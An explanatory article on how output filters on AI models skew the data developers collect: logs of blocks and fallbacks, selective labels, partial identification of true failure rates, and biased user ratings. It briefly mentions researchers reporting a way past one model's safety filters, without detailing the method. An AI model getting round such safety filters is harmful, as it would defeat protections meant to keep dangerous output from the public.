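# How output filtering biases the deployment data that AI developers learn from

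## What happens to a response when an output filter stops it?

An output filter is a system, separate from an AI model, that checks the model's response and can stop, cut short, rewrite or replace it before the user sees it. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run these filters to keep dangerous or abusive text away from the public. Many also run an input filter, which checks the user's request in the same way. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models served through an API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) have built-in safety mechanisms such as input and output filters or automatic prompt rewriting.

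Filters also affect what a company can learn about its own model. Developers watch how people use a released model and often use what they find to train the next one. A blocked response leaves different data from a response that somebody read, and the difference depends on where the filter runs in the system and what it does when it blocks something.

### What developers collect from real use

Deployment data means the logs, ratings, preference data and incident reports that a developer gathers once a model is in public use.

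Logs are records that software writes automatically for each request, with details such as the time, the model, the length of the exchange and sometimes the text. Developers use them to bill customers, trace faults and spot misuse. Logs can also record how users react. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, records whether a user accepts or rejects an edit the model proposes, according to the company's guide to monitoring the tool.

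Ratings are explicit judgments, such as a thumbs-up or a written complaint. They help developers compare model versions and find bad answers, and they can be about the filter as well as the model. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its filters.

Preference data records which of two or more responses a person preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, and then train the main model to produce responses that score well. Some of this data never passes through a public product, so a filter on that product cannot affect it. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, the company engages paid workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and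 adversarial testing.

Developers mainly use incident reports to fix particular faults. For example, in June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past the filters on an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

### The path of one request

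When a programmer asks a chatbot to look for security flaws in a web server's code, the AI developer's computers receive the request along with the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached files and perhaps the results of a web search. Anthropic tells users that the filters on its Fable models check all of this, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

The input filter acts first. It uses a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for a category of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the filter stops the request, and the main model may write nothing. Otherwise, the main model starts writing its response piece by piece.

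The output filter then scores the response. It can score the whole text before the user sees any of it, which delays the answer, or score the text as it streams, in which case the user may have read the opening before the filter stops the response. With agents, which are models that run commands or send messages on a user's behalf, a check on the finished response may come after the model has already acted.

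Some designs do not fully separate the two checks. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes one such design in Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model. A probe reads the main model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which assesses the input and output together.

Whatever passes the filter goes to the programmer, who may use the advice, ask a follow-up question, rate the response or leave. The log stores part of this.

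### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier gives text a score or grade, and a person has to choose the level that triggers action. Microsoft's commercial filter, Azure AI Content Safety, grades the severity of text in each category of harm as Safe, Low, Medium or High. A company that sets the threshold at Medium lets through text graded Low. Lowering the threshold to Low would block more harmful text, but also more acceptable text.

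A false positive is an acceptable request or response that the filter stops, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured both on a test set of 1,250 conversations about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The team, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, sent prompts written by trained annotators to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filtering switched off. People then labelled every prompt and response, so the researchers knew what the filter would have hidden.

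The labellers rated 46 responses as harmful, meaning Medium or above. When the filter, set at Medium, screened only responses, it caught 16 of these and missed 30. It stopped 120 conversations in total (9.60%), so 104 of the responses it stopped were ones the labellers had not rated harmful. Annotators had deliberately included many harmful prompts in the test set, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic, but they do show that a stopped response should not be assumed to be harmful.

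Placement mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues counted how often a conversation ended with a relevant, harmless answer on the user's screen, and how often it ended with a harmful one:

| Filter placement | Relevant, harmless answer shown | Harmful answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Request only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% |

With no filter, harmful answers reached the screen in 3.68% of conversations. The researchers think the gap in the middle column probably arises because modern models already decline or safely handle most harmful requests, so a filter on the request blocks many exchanges that would have ended well. Blocking them also removes the evidence that they would have ended well. The study counts every harmless prompt that ends in a block as a failure, "regardless of the unobserved response that the generator might have produced".

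### Five interventions and three losses

An output filter can act in several ways, and each leaves a different record in the logs. In the table, "original response" means what the requested model wrote, or would have written, without the filter. The log entries for blocking before generation, cut-off and fallback follow Anthropic's API. For the other two actions, the entries depend on how a company builds its logs.

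| Intervention | Does the original response exist? | Who or what has judged it? | What can the user react to? | Which model does the log name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block before generation | No | Nobody; the filter scored only the request | A refusal notice | The requested model, with an empty answer |
| Block after generation | Yes, in full | The filter, and a person if the developer arranges a review | A refusal notice | Usually the requested model, with a mark for the block |
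| Cut-off mid-response | In part | The filter, on the part that exists | The fragment, if it reached the screen | The requested model, with partial text |
| Rewrite | Yes, in full | The filter, and a person if the developer arranges a review | The rewritten text | Varies; a second model may have written what the user read |
| Fallback to a weaker model | No, or only a fragment | The filter, on the request or the fragment | The weaker model's answer | The weaker model, with a separate record of the switch |

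Stopping a response has different effects on the text, the judgement of harm and the user's reaction. Suppose that the filter stops a finished answer to the programmer with the web server. The developer may have kept the text, in which case a security engineer could read it a week later and conclude that it was harmless, which is a better judgement than the filter's score. But the engineer cannot tell from the text whether the advice worked, whether it contained a mistake that only someone with the running server would notice, or whether the programmer meant to break into somebody else's machine. The programmer never saw the answer, so there was no reaction to record.

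A blocked response can be stored, read and graded like any other. Anthropic, for instance, announced in June 2026 that it keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. In the Microsoft and Goodfire test set, every response has a human label for harm, including the 120 that the filter would have stopped, but none has a reaction from a real user, because annotators wrote the prompts. The labellers also scored relevance on a three-point scale, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for what a user might have thought.

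If the system blocks a request before the model generates a response, the developer also has no response text. The developer can rerun the stored request later, but a model's answers vary between runs, so the result is a sample of what the user might have received.

Rewriting a flagged response keeps the user in the conversation, but the user then reacts to the rewrite instead of the original. In the pipeline that Hu and colleagues tested, a small model rewrites the flagged response, the filter scores the new version once, and the system blocks it if it still fails. This cut the share of blocked conversations from 9.60% to 0.24%, and human reviewers found all 117 delivered rewrites safe and relevant. However, in a review of 109 examples, the 37 substantive rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382 in the originals. The other 72 had become refusals, which averaged 61 words, down from 326,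 and some answers related to self-harm had lost their information about crisis services. A user who gives a rewritten answer a thumbs-down is rating the rewriting model's work, but developers will attribute that rating to the main model unless the log keeps both versions and records which model wrote each.

### Claude Fable 5 as an example

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of vetted partners, but different filters. Anthropic lists four areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one; and the development of frontier AI models. When a request triggers one of these classifiers, the user gets a fallback answer from Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the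 time. The filter for frontier AI development began working this way two days after launch.

According to Anthropic, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is a share of sessions, not requests, and it averages over very different users. Anthropic had set most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back, so the filters would have triggered constantly for biologists but hardly ever for novelists. Reactions to Fable 5's own work in biology were therefore bound to be scarce, however many biologists tried it.

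Many of the diverted requests were harmless because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it believes are probably benign, a practice it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepts the extra false positives to be more confident that it will catch the dangerous requests. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

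For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories behind this choice. The filter is meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk "dual use" work, such as penetration testing. Low-risk dual use includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Ordinary debugging and installing security patches count as benign, so a block there is probably a false positive. The request from the programmer with the web server falls somewhere in the last two groups, so the filter could easily block Fable 5's answer even though the programmer asked for nothing the company considers dangerous. Anthropic can also adjust the margin, as it later did in biology so that far fewer benign requests trigger the classifier.

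Accounts differ on how far a flagged request gets. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, described the classifiers as screening each prompt beforehand, so that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. That fits many cases, but Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, also provides for a stop after partial output. A sample record in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows an answer that breaks off after a greeting. Fable 5 therefore belongs in more than one row of the table, and a fragment of the original response exists for some fallbacks.

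### How the switch appears in the log

The user's response and the log entry depend on how the request came in. Anthropic (2026) explains that in the company's own apps, the fallback to another model is automatic and the user gets a notice naming the model that answered. Through the API, the request ends in a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. In some other interfaces, the fallback is automatic and the system writes a "session event" each time.

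An API refusal is easy to overlook because it arrives as a successful reply, so a customer who counts only error messages will miss it. The sample in Anthropic's documentation has the standard web code for success, lists Fable 5 as the model, contains no text and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The stop reason is the same when the model itself declines a request, and Anthropic tells developers to check a separate category field to see which classifier, if any, was responsible. Other software may use a different name for the event. Inspect, the testing tool of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records it as "content_filter".

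If the customer has turned on fallback, the main model field contains Opus 4.8. A marker in the response shows where it switched from one model to the other, and a list of attempts shows that Fable 5 ran first. The full record is fairly complete, but someone who reads only the main field will see an ordinary Opus conversation and won't know that the user had asked for Fable 5.

When a filter stops a streaming response partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the words Fable 5 has already written. The user sees a single answer, and a rating of it can't be cleanly attributed to either model. If the response is not streaming, Anthropic's system leaves out Fable 5's fragment and Opus 4.8 starts again, though the log still counts the fragment's words for billing.

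Claude Code logs a refusal as its own event, separate from errors and answers, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. A flag on the event marks refusals that the system had already retried on another model, so the user never saw them. According to Anthropic's guide, those events lack the field for the category of harm. Claude Code's log can therefore show that the system switched models, but not whether biology, cybersecurity or something else triggered the switch, even though the API's own handover marker can carry that information.

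One trigger can also affect many later turns. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back by hand. Through the API, the system keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model, if they still allow fallback. Anthropic notes that these later turns have no handover marker, because no model declined anything. If our programmer's question about security flaws triggers the filter and ten harmless questions about page layout follow, Opus 4.8 may answer all eleven, but only the first answer will have a handover marker.

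## Why can delivered responses not show how often a model fails?

A developer might try to measure how often its model writes something harmful by having people judge a sample of the responses users received. The share judged harmful is the visible failure rate. The true failure rate is the share of all the model's responses that are harmful, including those the filter stopped. A working filter stops a larger share of harmful responses than of harmless ones, so the visible rate is lower than the true one, and judging more delivered responses does not remove the difference.

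### Selective labels in courts, banks and filters

Courts have the same problem with bail. A judge has to predict whether a defendant would come back for trial if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Nobody knows how many of the other 26.4% would have failed to appear if released, because they were in jail.

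Lenders can learn whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to test a machine learning system on its loan officers' past decisions. The company could check repayment when the system would have refused someone the officers had approved, but not when it would have approved someone they had refused, because no loan had been made.

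Both are examples of selective labels, a data problem in which people see an outcome only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

An output filter creates the same lopsided evidence as the loan officers did. From delivered responses, a developer can estimate how many harmful and harmless ones a stricter filter would have stopped, but not what else a looser filter would have let through. A new filter trained on those responses has the same gap in its training data.

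Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use a notation for bail and lending that also fits a filter:

| Symbol | Bail | Loan | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, recorded facts | Charge, criminal record | Income, credit history | Topic, length, classifier score, and the text if the developer keeps it |
| U, unrecorded facts | Demeanour in court | The loan officer's impression | The user's purpose and skill |
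| D, the decision | 1 for release, 0 for jail | 1 for approval, 0 for refusal | 1 for delivery, 0 for a block |
| Y*, the true outcome | Would the defendant miss court if free? | Would the applicant default? | Is the response harmful? What would the user do with it? |
| Y, the observed outcome | Y* for released defendants only | Y* for approved applicants only | Y* for delivered responses only, unless somebody judges stored text |

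The filter has two outcomes because a blocked response can still be harmful text, whereas the user's reaction to it never happens.

When a response is blocked (D = 0), Chen and colleagues record Y as "not a number", meaning unknown. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2024) instead defines Y as D multiplied by Y*, so Y is 0 whenever D is 0. This works if the analyst keeps D alongside Y, but a developer who looks only at Y will count every blocked response as harmless.

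### Two worlds with the same logs

The following example is invented. In each world, a model writes a million responses and a filter checks them all. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the developer finds every harmful response that is delivered.

| | World A | World C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses written | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful responses stopped | 18,000 (90%) | 8,000 (80%) |
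| Harmless responses stopped | 9,800 (1%) | 19,800 (2%) |
| **Total blocked** | **27,800** | **27,800** |
| **Total delivered** | **972,200** | **972,200** |
| **Harmful responses delivered** | **2,000** | **2,000** |
| Visible failure rate | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| True failure rate | 2% | 1% |

The developer sees only the three rows in bold and the resulting visible failure rate, which are all the same in both worlds. Yet the model in World A fails twice as often as the one in World C, and the filter in World C is worse both at catching failures and at letting harmless responses through. The developer should probably work on the model in World A, but in World C the filter needs attention first, since 71% of what it blocks is harmless.

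If nobody judges the blocked responses, anywhere from none to all 27,800 of them could be harmful. Another 2,000 harmful responses got through, so the total is between 2,000 and 29,800 in a million, and the true failure rate is between 0.2% and 2.98%. Worlds A and C are two of the 27,801 possibilities. The range is 2.78 percentage points wide, which equals the share of responses that the filter blocked.

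Rambachan and colleagues give a formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the terms used here:

true failure rate = visible failure rate + share blocked × (harm rate among blocked responses − harm rate among delivered responses)

In World A, 64.7% of blocked responses are harmful, so the true rate is 0.21% + 0.0278 × (64.7% − 0.21%), or 2%. In World C, 28.8% of blocked responses are harmful, and the same calculation gives 1%. The developer knows every term in this calculation except the harm rate among blocked responses.

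Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the developer collected 100 million responses in the same proportions, the range would still run from 0.2% to 2.98%. Chen and colleagues show the same for a model's error rate. Even with unlimited data, the error rate measured on labelled cases approaches the rate for those cases, which generally differs from the rate for everyone.

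Even a filter that blocks under 3% of responses can leave the rate of harmful responses very uncertain, because they are so rare that a small number of unjudged responses can include most of them. In the New York example, the overall rate of missing court would be 11.2% if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court and 37.6% if all of them would have, so the upper figure is a little over three times the lower one. In the filter example, the missing share is only about a tenth as large, but the upper figure is almost fifteen times the lower one.

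### When nobody counts the removals

The upper limit of 2.98% depends on knowing that the filter blocked 27,800 responses. Statisticians call data censored when the record shows that a value is missing or cut off, and truncated when whole cases are missing and the record doesn't show that they existed. An insurance policy that pays at most $100,000 produces censored data, because a larger loss is recorded as $100,000 and the insurer still knows that the loss was at least that big. A $500 deductible produces truncated data, because the insurer never learns of smaller losses and cannot tell how many there were.

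Filter data are censored if the log marks each block and truncated if the analyst receives only delivered responses. Truncation makes the failure rate much harder to estimate. An analyst who has 972,200 delivered responses, 2,000 of them harmful, and no count of blocks can't rule out that the filter stopped a million others. The true failure rate would then be between 0.1%, if none of the blocked responses were harmful, and 51%, if all of them were. Without some limit on the number of blocks, the rate could be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

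Careless log handling can turn censored data into truncated data. On Anthropic's API, for example, a team that deletes empty replies before its analysis may also delete refusals, and a team that sorts requests by the main model field will leave fallbacks out of the stronger model's record. The staff who run a filter could therefore have a full count of its blocks while colleagues training the next model have no count at all.

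### Why the usual corrections fail

Missing data are often harmless. If a server fault deleted 27,800 responses at random, the rest would still give a good estimate of the true failure rate.

Data can also be missing at random in a looser sense, where a value's absence gives no further clue to what it was once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts. Suppose a developer blocks half of all chemistry answers by coin toss and delivers everything else. Chemistry answers are under-represented, but the delivered half resembles the blocked half, so the analyst can count each delivered chemistry answer twice. If 50 of 5,000 delivered chemistry answers are harmful, about 100 of the original 10,000 were.

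Data are missing not at random when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Kleinberg and colleagues give a stylised example in which judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, because they know the tattoos predict crime. The data don't record the tattoos, so an analyst who assumes that jailed young people would behave like released ones will underestimate the jailed group's risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an analyst can get a single answer if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of selection. The tattoo example fails the first condition because the judges' decisions depend on something the data don't record.

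For an analyst who knows only the topic and length of each exchange, the blocked responses are missing not at random, because even among chemistry answers of the same length, the filter is more likely to have removed the harmful ones. Treating the blocked responses as missing at random would mean assuming that only 0.21% of them were harmful, the same as among delivered responses, which makes no sense for a filter built to find harmful text.

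A judge may act on a defendant's manner, which no database records, but the filter uses only a score and a threshold. An analyst who also has the classifier's scores can therefore explain every block without any unrecorded factor. The correction still fails because it also needs positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed, and responses blocked by the threshold rule have none. Rambachan and colleagues assume a strict version of positivity, in which that chance is always at least some fixed amount above zero.

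A fixed threshold violates positivity. If the filter blocks every response that scores 0.8 or more, a response scoring 0.9 has no chance of delivery. In the coin-toss example, each delivered answer had a one-in-two chance of delivery, so it counted twice. The same rule would give the response scoring 0.9 a weight of one divided by zero, which is undefined, and there would be no delivered response with that score to weight.

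Bail law can have the same effect. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder, among other charges, may be ineligible for release. A model trained on released defendants can only make predictions about these people by extrapolating from defendants who differ from them.

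De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that when experts nearly always refuse a certain kind of case, the experts' prediction can stand in for the missing outcome. They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In a partly simulated version, the researchers set the outcomes so that every call that workers would confidently dismiss really was low risk. A model trained only on investigated calls did not learn this, and the error showed up only when the researchers also tested it on dismissed calls. Adding the workers' decisions to the training data fixed the error.

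The remedy relies on agreement between knowledgeable people as evidence that they are right. A filter with a fixed threshold always gives the same result for the same response, so its consistency is no evidence of accuracy. Counting every blocked response as harmful would give a failure rate of 2.98%, which is too high in both worlds. That assumption would be especially poor for filters with a large safety margin, like those on Claude Fable 5.

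Newer statistical methods do not avoid the problem either. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set of cases, so it could appeal to a developer that uses an AI grader to score its logs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested several versions on house prices, making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. None of the methods, including the classical one, remained valid, even though this selection was far weaker than a filter's.

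### Assumptions that narrow the range

Rambachan and colleagues offer a compromise between assuming nothing and assuming that data are missing at random. The analyst limits how far the harm rate among blocked cases can differ from the rate among observed ones, then calculates the resulting range for the overall harm rate. The table shows the ranges for several limits in the invented example.

| Assumption | Range for the true failure rate | Worlds still possible |
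|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% to 2.98% | A and C |
| Blocked responses are harmful exactly as often as delivered ones | 0.21% | Neither |
| Blocked responses are harmful at most twice as often as delivered ones | 0.20% to 0.21% | Neither |
| The filter catches between 80% and 90% of harmful responses | 1% to 2% | A and C |
| A random group of users gets a looser filter (results invented for World C) | 0.5% to 1.7% | C |

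A limit on the ratio that makes sense in lending would be far too low for a filter. Banks often start from the default rate among approved applicants and adjust it for those they refused, and a ratio of two might be a cautious choice there. But blocked responses are about 315 times as likely to be harmful as delivered ones in World A, and about 140 times as likely in World C. An analyst who used a typical limit from banking would get a narrow range that excluded both worlds.

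The filter's catch rate is a more natural starting point. If the filter catches 90% of harmful responses, the 2,000 that got through are the remaining 10%, so there were 20,000 in all. If it catches 80%, there were 10,000. The logs rule out a catch rate above 93.3%, since the number of harmful responses blocked would then exceed the total number of blocks. But when the catch rate is high, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot, and a rate measured on a test set may not hold for real users. In the Microsoft and Goodfire test, the filter caught 16 of 46 harmful responses, or 35%. At that catch rate, the true failure rate in the example would be 0.31%.

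Another option is a proxy, a second outcome that is available for every case. A lender might use default on a different loan, and a developer might run an automatic grader on all responses, blocked or not. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often for unobserved cases as for observed ones. This assumption can produce a badly wrong estimate when harm is rare. A useless grader that called every response harmless would be correct on 99.8% of delivered responses. If the developer assumed the same accuracy for blocked responses, it would conclude that just 0.2% of them were harmful, the same estimate it would get by assuming that outcomes were missing at random.

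Differences between decision-makers can help as well. New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so a defendant whom one judge jailed might have gone free under another. Developers can create similar differences by giving randomly chosen users different filter thresholds. Suppose that in World C a looser filter blocks 12,000 responses per million and lets 5,000 harmful ones through. The true rate must then be between 0.5% and 1.7%, which excludes World A. However, the looser filter delivers 3,000 more harmful responses per million, and developers still learn nothing about the responses that both filters block.

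Chen and colleagues show that an exact answer is possible with several decision-makers, but only under a further assumption, which they call overly strong. Roughly, the cases on which decision-makers differ must be no riskier or safer than the rest. Responses between two thresholds do not meet this condition, because they score higher than most responses and lower than the most suspicious ones. With the World C figures, the exact formula gives a true failure rate of 19%, more than ten times the highest possible value.

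Manski argues that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible, and he calls reporting exact figures on weak grounds "incredible certitude". A wide range can still be enough for a decision. A developer that had promised to keep its true failure rate below 5% could show that it had done so without looking at any blocked responses. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to test their main result, that ranking defendants by an algorithm's predictions could reduce failures to appear in court by 24.7% without jailing more people. Even if everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58.3% of that reduction would remain.

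### Storing the blocked text

A developer that keeps the responses its filter blocks might object that none of this applies to it. Unlike a bank, which cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, the developer can read the blocked responses. If reviewers judged a random sample of them, they would find about 65% harmful in World A and 29% in World C, so they could easily tell the two worlds apart.

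The objection is right about the failure rate. Whether a response is dangerous or abusive depends largely on its text, which still exists and which reviewers can still check. But requests stopped before the model wrote anything leave no response to review, and reviewers make mistakes, especially on dual-use answers.

The developer must check delivered responses just as carefully. In professional basketball, for example, uneven checking can make referees look more accurate than they are. After close games, the NBA reviews every foul that referees called in the last two minutes, but lists only the non-calls that its reviewers consider important. In *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, Guan and Zhou (2026) counted 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls in the reports on 223 games. Referees therefore called at most 78% of the true fouls. If the reviewers listed only 60% of the missed fouls,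 the figure would be 68%, and if they listed 30%, it would be 51%.

A company that reads every blocked response but relies on complaints to find harmful delivered ones also can't tell how often its model fails. In World A, it would find 18,000 harmful responses among those blocked. If users reported another 2,000, the filter would appear to catch 90% of harmful responses. But if users reported only half of the harmful responses delivered, the filter would actually catch 82%, and the model's failure rate would be 2.2%.

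Stored text is much less help with the second outcome, what users would have done with the response. Suppose a model writes 10,000 harmless answers to biologists and a cautious filter blocks 6,000 of them. Of the 4,000 biologists who receive an answer, 3,000 find that it works in the laboratory. Reviewers then read all the blocked answers and correctly judge them safe, so the company knows exactly how many false positives it had. But the share of the 10,000 answers that would have worked could still be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the same range as before the review. Expert reviewers might narrow that range by spotting obvious mistakes, but they could only predict the laboratory results, because nobody tried the blocked answers.

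## How does filtering distort user ratings and preference data?

Users can rate only the answers that the filter lets through, and they don't rate most of those. Neither the filter nor the users select answers at random. The invented example below follows 10,000 answers about biology. "Liked" means that the user was satisfied with the answer, or would have been if the filter had let it through.

| Stage | Liked | Disliked | Share liked |
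|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| The filter delivers | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Users rate | 12 | 24 | 33% |

Here the filter blocks more of the answers users would have liked, because detailed laboratory advice is more useful to a biologist than vague advice, and a classifier is also more likely to flag it as dangerous. Then 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating.

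The developer sees 36 ratings and an approval rate of 33%. If it knew the 2% and 6% response rates, it could calculate that the 12 positive ratings represent 600 delivered answers and the 24 negative ratings represent 400, which gives the correct approval rate of 60% for delivered answers. But it could not calculate the 80% rate for all answers, because none of the ratings cover the 9,000 blocked ones.

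### Who leaves a rating

Ratings are scarce even without a filter. According to Adobe's *Better AI requires better human collaboration* (2026), an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations found feedback of any kind in only 3.89% of them. Annoyed people are usually more likely to give feedback than satisfied ones.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested how much this can distort an estimate of quality. The study used a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. Sorting the prompts into topics, and dropping the roughly half that fitted none, left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. The correct share of satisfied users was 62.5%.

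The researchers then hid the scores and simulated the ratings. In each topic, a satisfied user had a 2% to 12% chance of leaving a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Plain average of ratings | Average weighted by each topic's traffic | Best method |
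|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic corrects for some subjects attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a subject. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts are not enough to determine three unknowns, which are the share of users who are satisfied and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. For example, if 10,000 answers receive 200 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, a third of users could be satisfied, with 6% of each group rating. Or 80% could be satisfied, with 2.5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users rating.

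The best method adds outside assumptions about the response rates. It assumes that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one, with a wide margin around both figures. With a maximum ratio of 10:1, this gave an estimate of 54.8% and a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. The interval contained the correct figure in all 50 repeats of the simulation.

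That test somewhat favoured the method, because 7% is the middle of the range that the simulation used. A real company would have to find its own figure, and its dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of all answers, not of satisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of users are satisfied and calculating the response rates from that. But putting those rates back into the equations gives about 50% satisfied, whatever the counts were. They argue that the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. That may be true, but the centre of the interval still comes mostly from the guess. Their other suggestion, checking the result against a small sample that people have judged, is more useful.

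They also cite a real deployment where ratings suggested a quality of 34% and the "recovered" true figure was 83%. The source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which describes an invention publicly so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi co-wrote both documents. The abstract of the 2025 publication names no deployment and gives neither number, and "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction method rather than from people checking answers. In the 2026 simulations, the core method from the 2025 publication was off by 26 points, and its interval missed the correct figure in all 50 repeats. The 34% and 83% are therefore poor evidence of how large the bias is in real products.

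### Learning from what users copy

Users who never click a thumbs-up may still copy an answer into a document. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a way to train a reward model on such behaviour. This is difficult because an uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be a good answer of a kind people seldom copy, such as a reply in a casual chat.

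ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user likes it, and a, that the user would act on liking it. A copy requires both. If the user does not copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

p × (1 − a) / (1 − p × a)

If an answer has an 80% probability of being liked (p = 80%) and the user doesn't copy it, that probability falls. For a factual answer that satisfied users copy 90% of the time (a = 90%), it falls to 29%. For a chat reply that they copy 10% of the time (a = 10%), it falls only to 78%. The system trains on these revised probabilities, updates its estimates of p and a, and repeats the process.

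The team tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets that already contained a judgement of every answer, hiding most of the judgements to imitate copying. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| Dataset | Every uncopied answer treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
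| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Preventing the system from learning a separate value of a for each answer lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65, so differences in how readily users respond clearly matter. A small Qwen model trained with the better reward model was also safer, scoring 0.93 on a test of harmful requests, against 0.84 with the simplest method.

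Like the ratings method, ImplicitRM has to separate two unknowns that appear in the data only as a product. If 8% of users copy an answer, it could be that 80% liked it and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 80% of those copied it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct.

### When the chance of feedback is zero

Neither method can correct for a filter that always blocks certain answers. Both need positivity, which a fixed threshold breaks.

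In ImplicitRM, a is the probability that users copy an answer they like, so a blocked answer has a = 0. The missing copy then adds no information, and the formula returns p, the probability of a like estimated from other answers, unchanged. The result is worse if the system has no record of the block. It might treat a blocked biology answer as an ordinary factual one with a = 90%, and lower the estimated probability that users would like it from 80% to 29% even though no user saw it. Wang and colleagues varied the share of liked answers that users copied from 10% to 90%, but didn't test zero.

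The ratings method has a similar gap. If a whole topic has no ratings, its estimate moves towards the average of the other topics. If the filter blocks only part of a topic, the method treats the blocked answers as equal in quality to the delivered ones. In the biology example at the start, even a perfect correction would give 60%.

A developer could instead ask another AI model to rate the blocked answers, but that model may miss problems a user would notice. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested models on real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. Each model revised the answer once with the complaint and once without it. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

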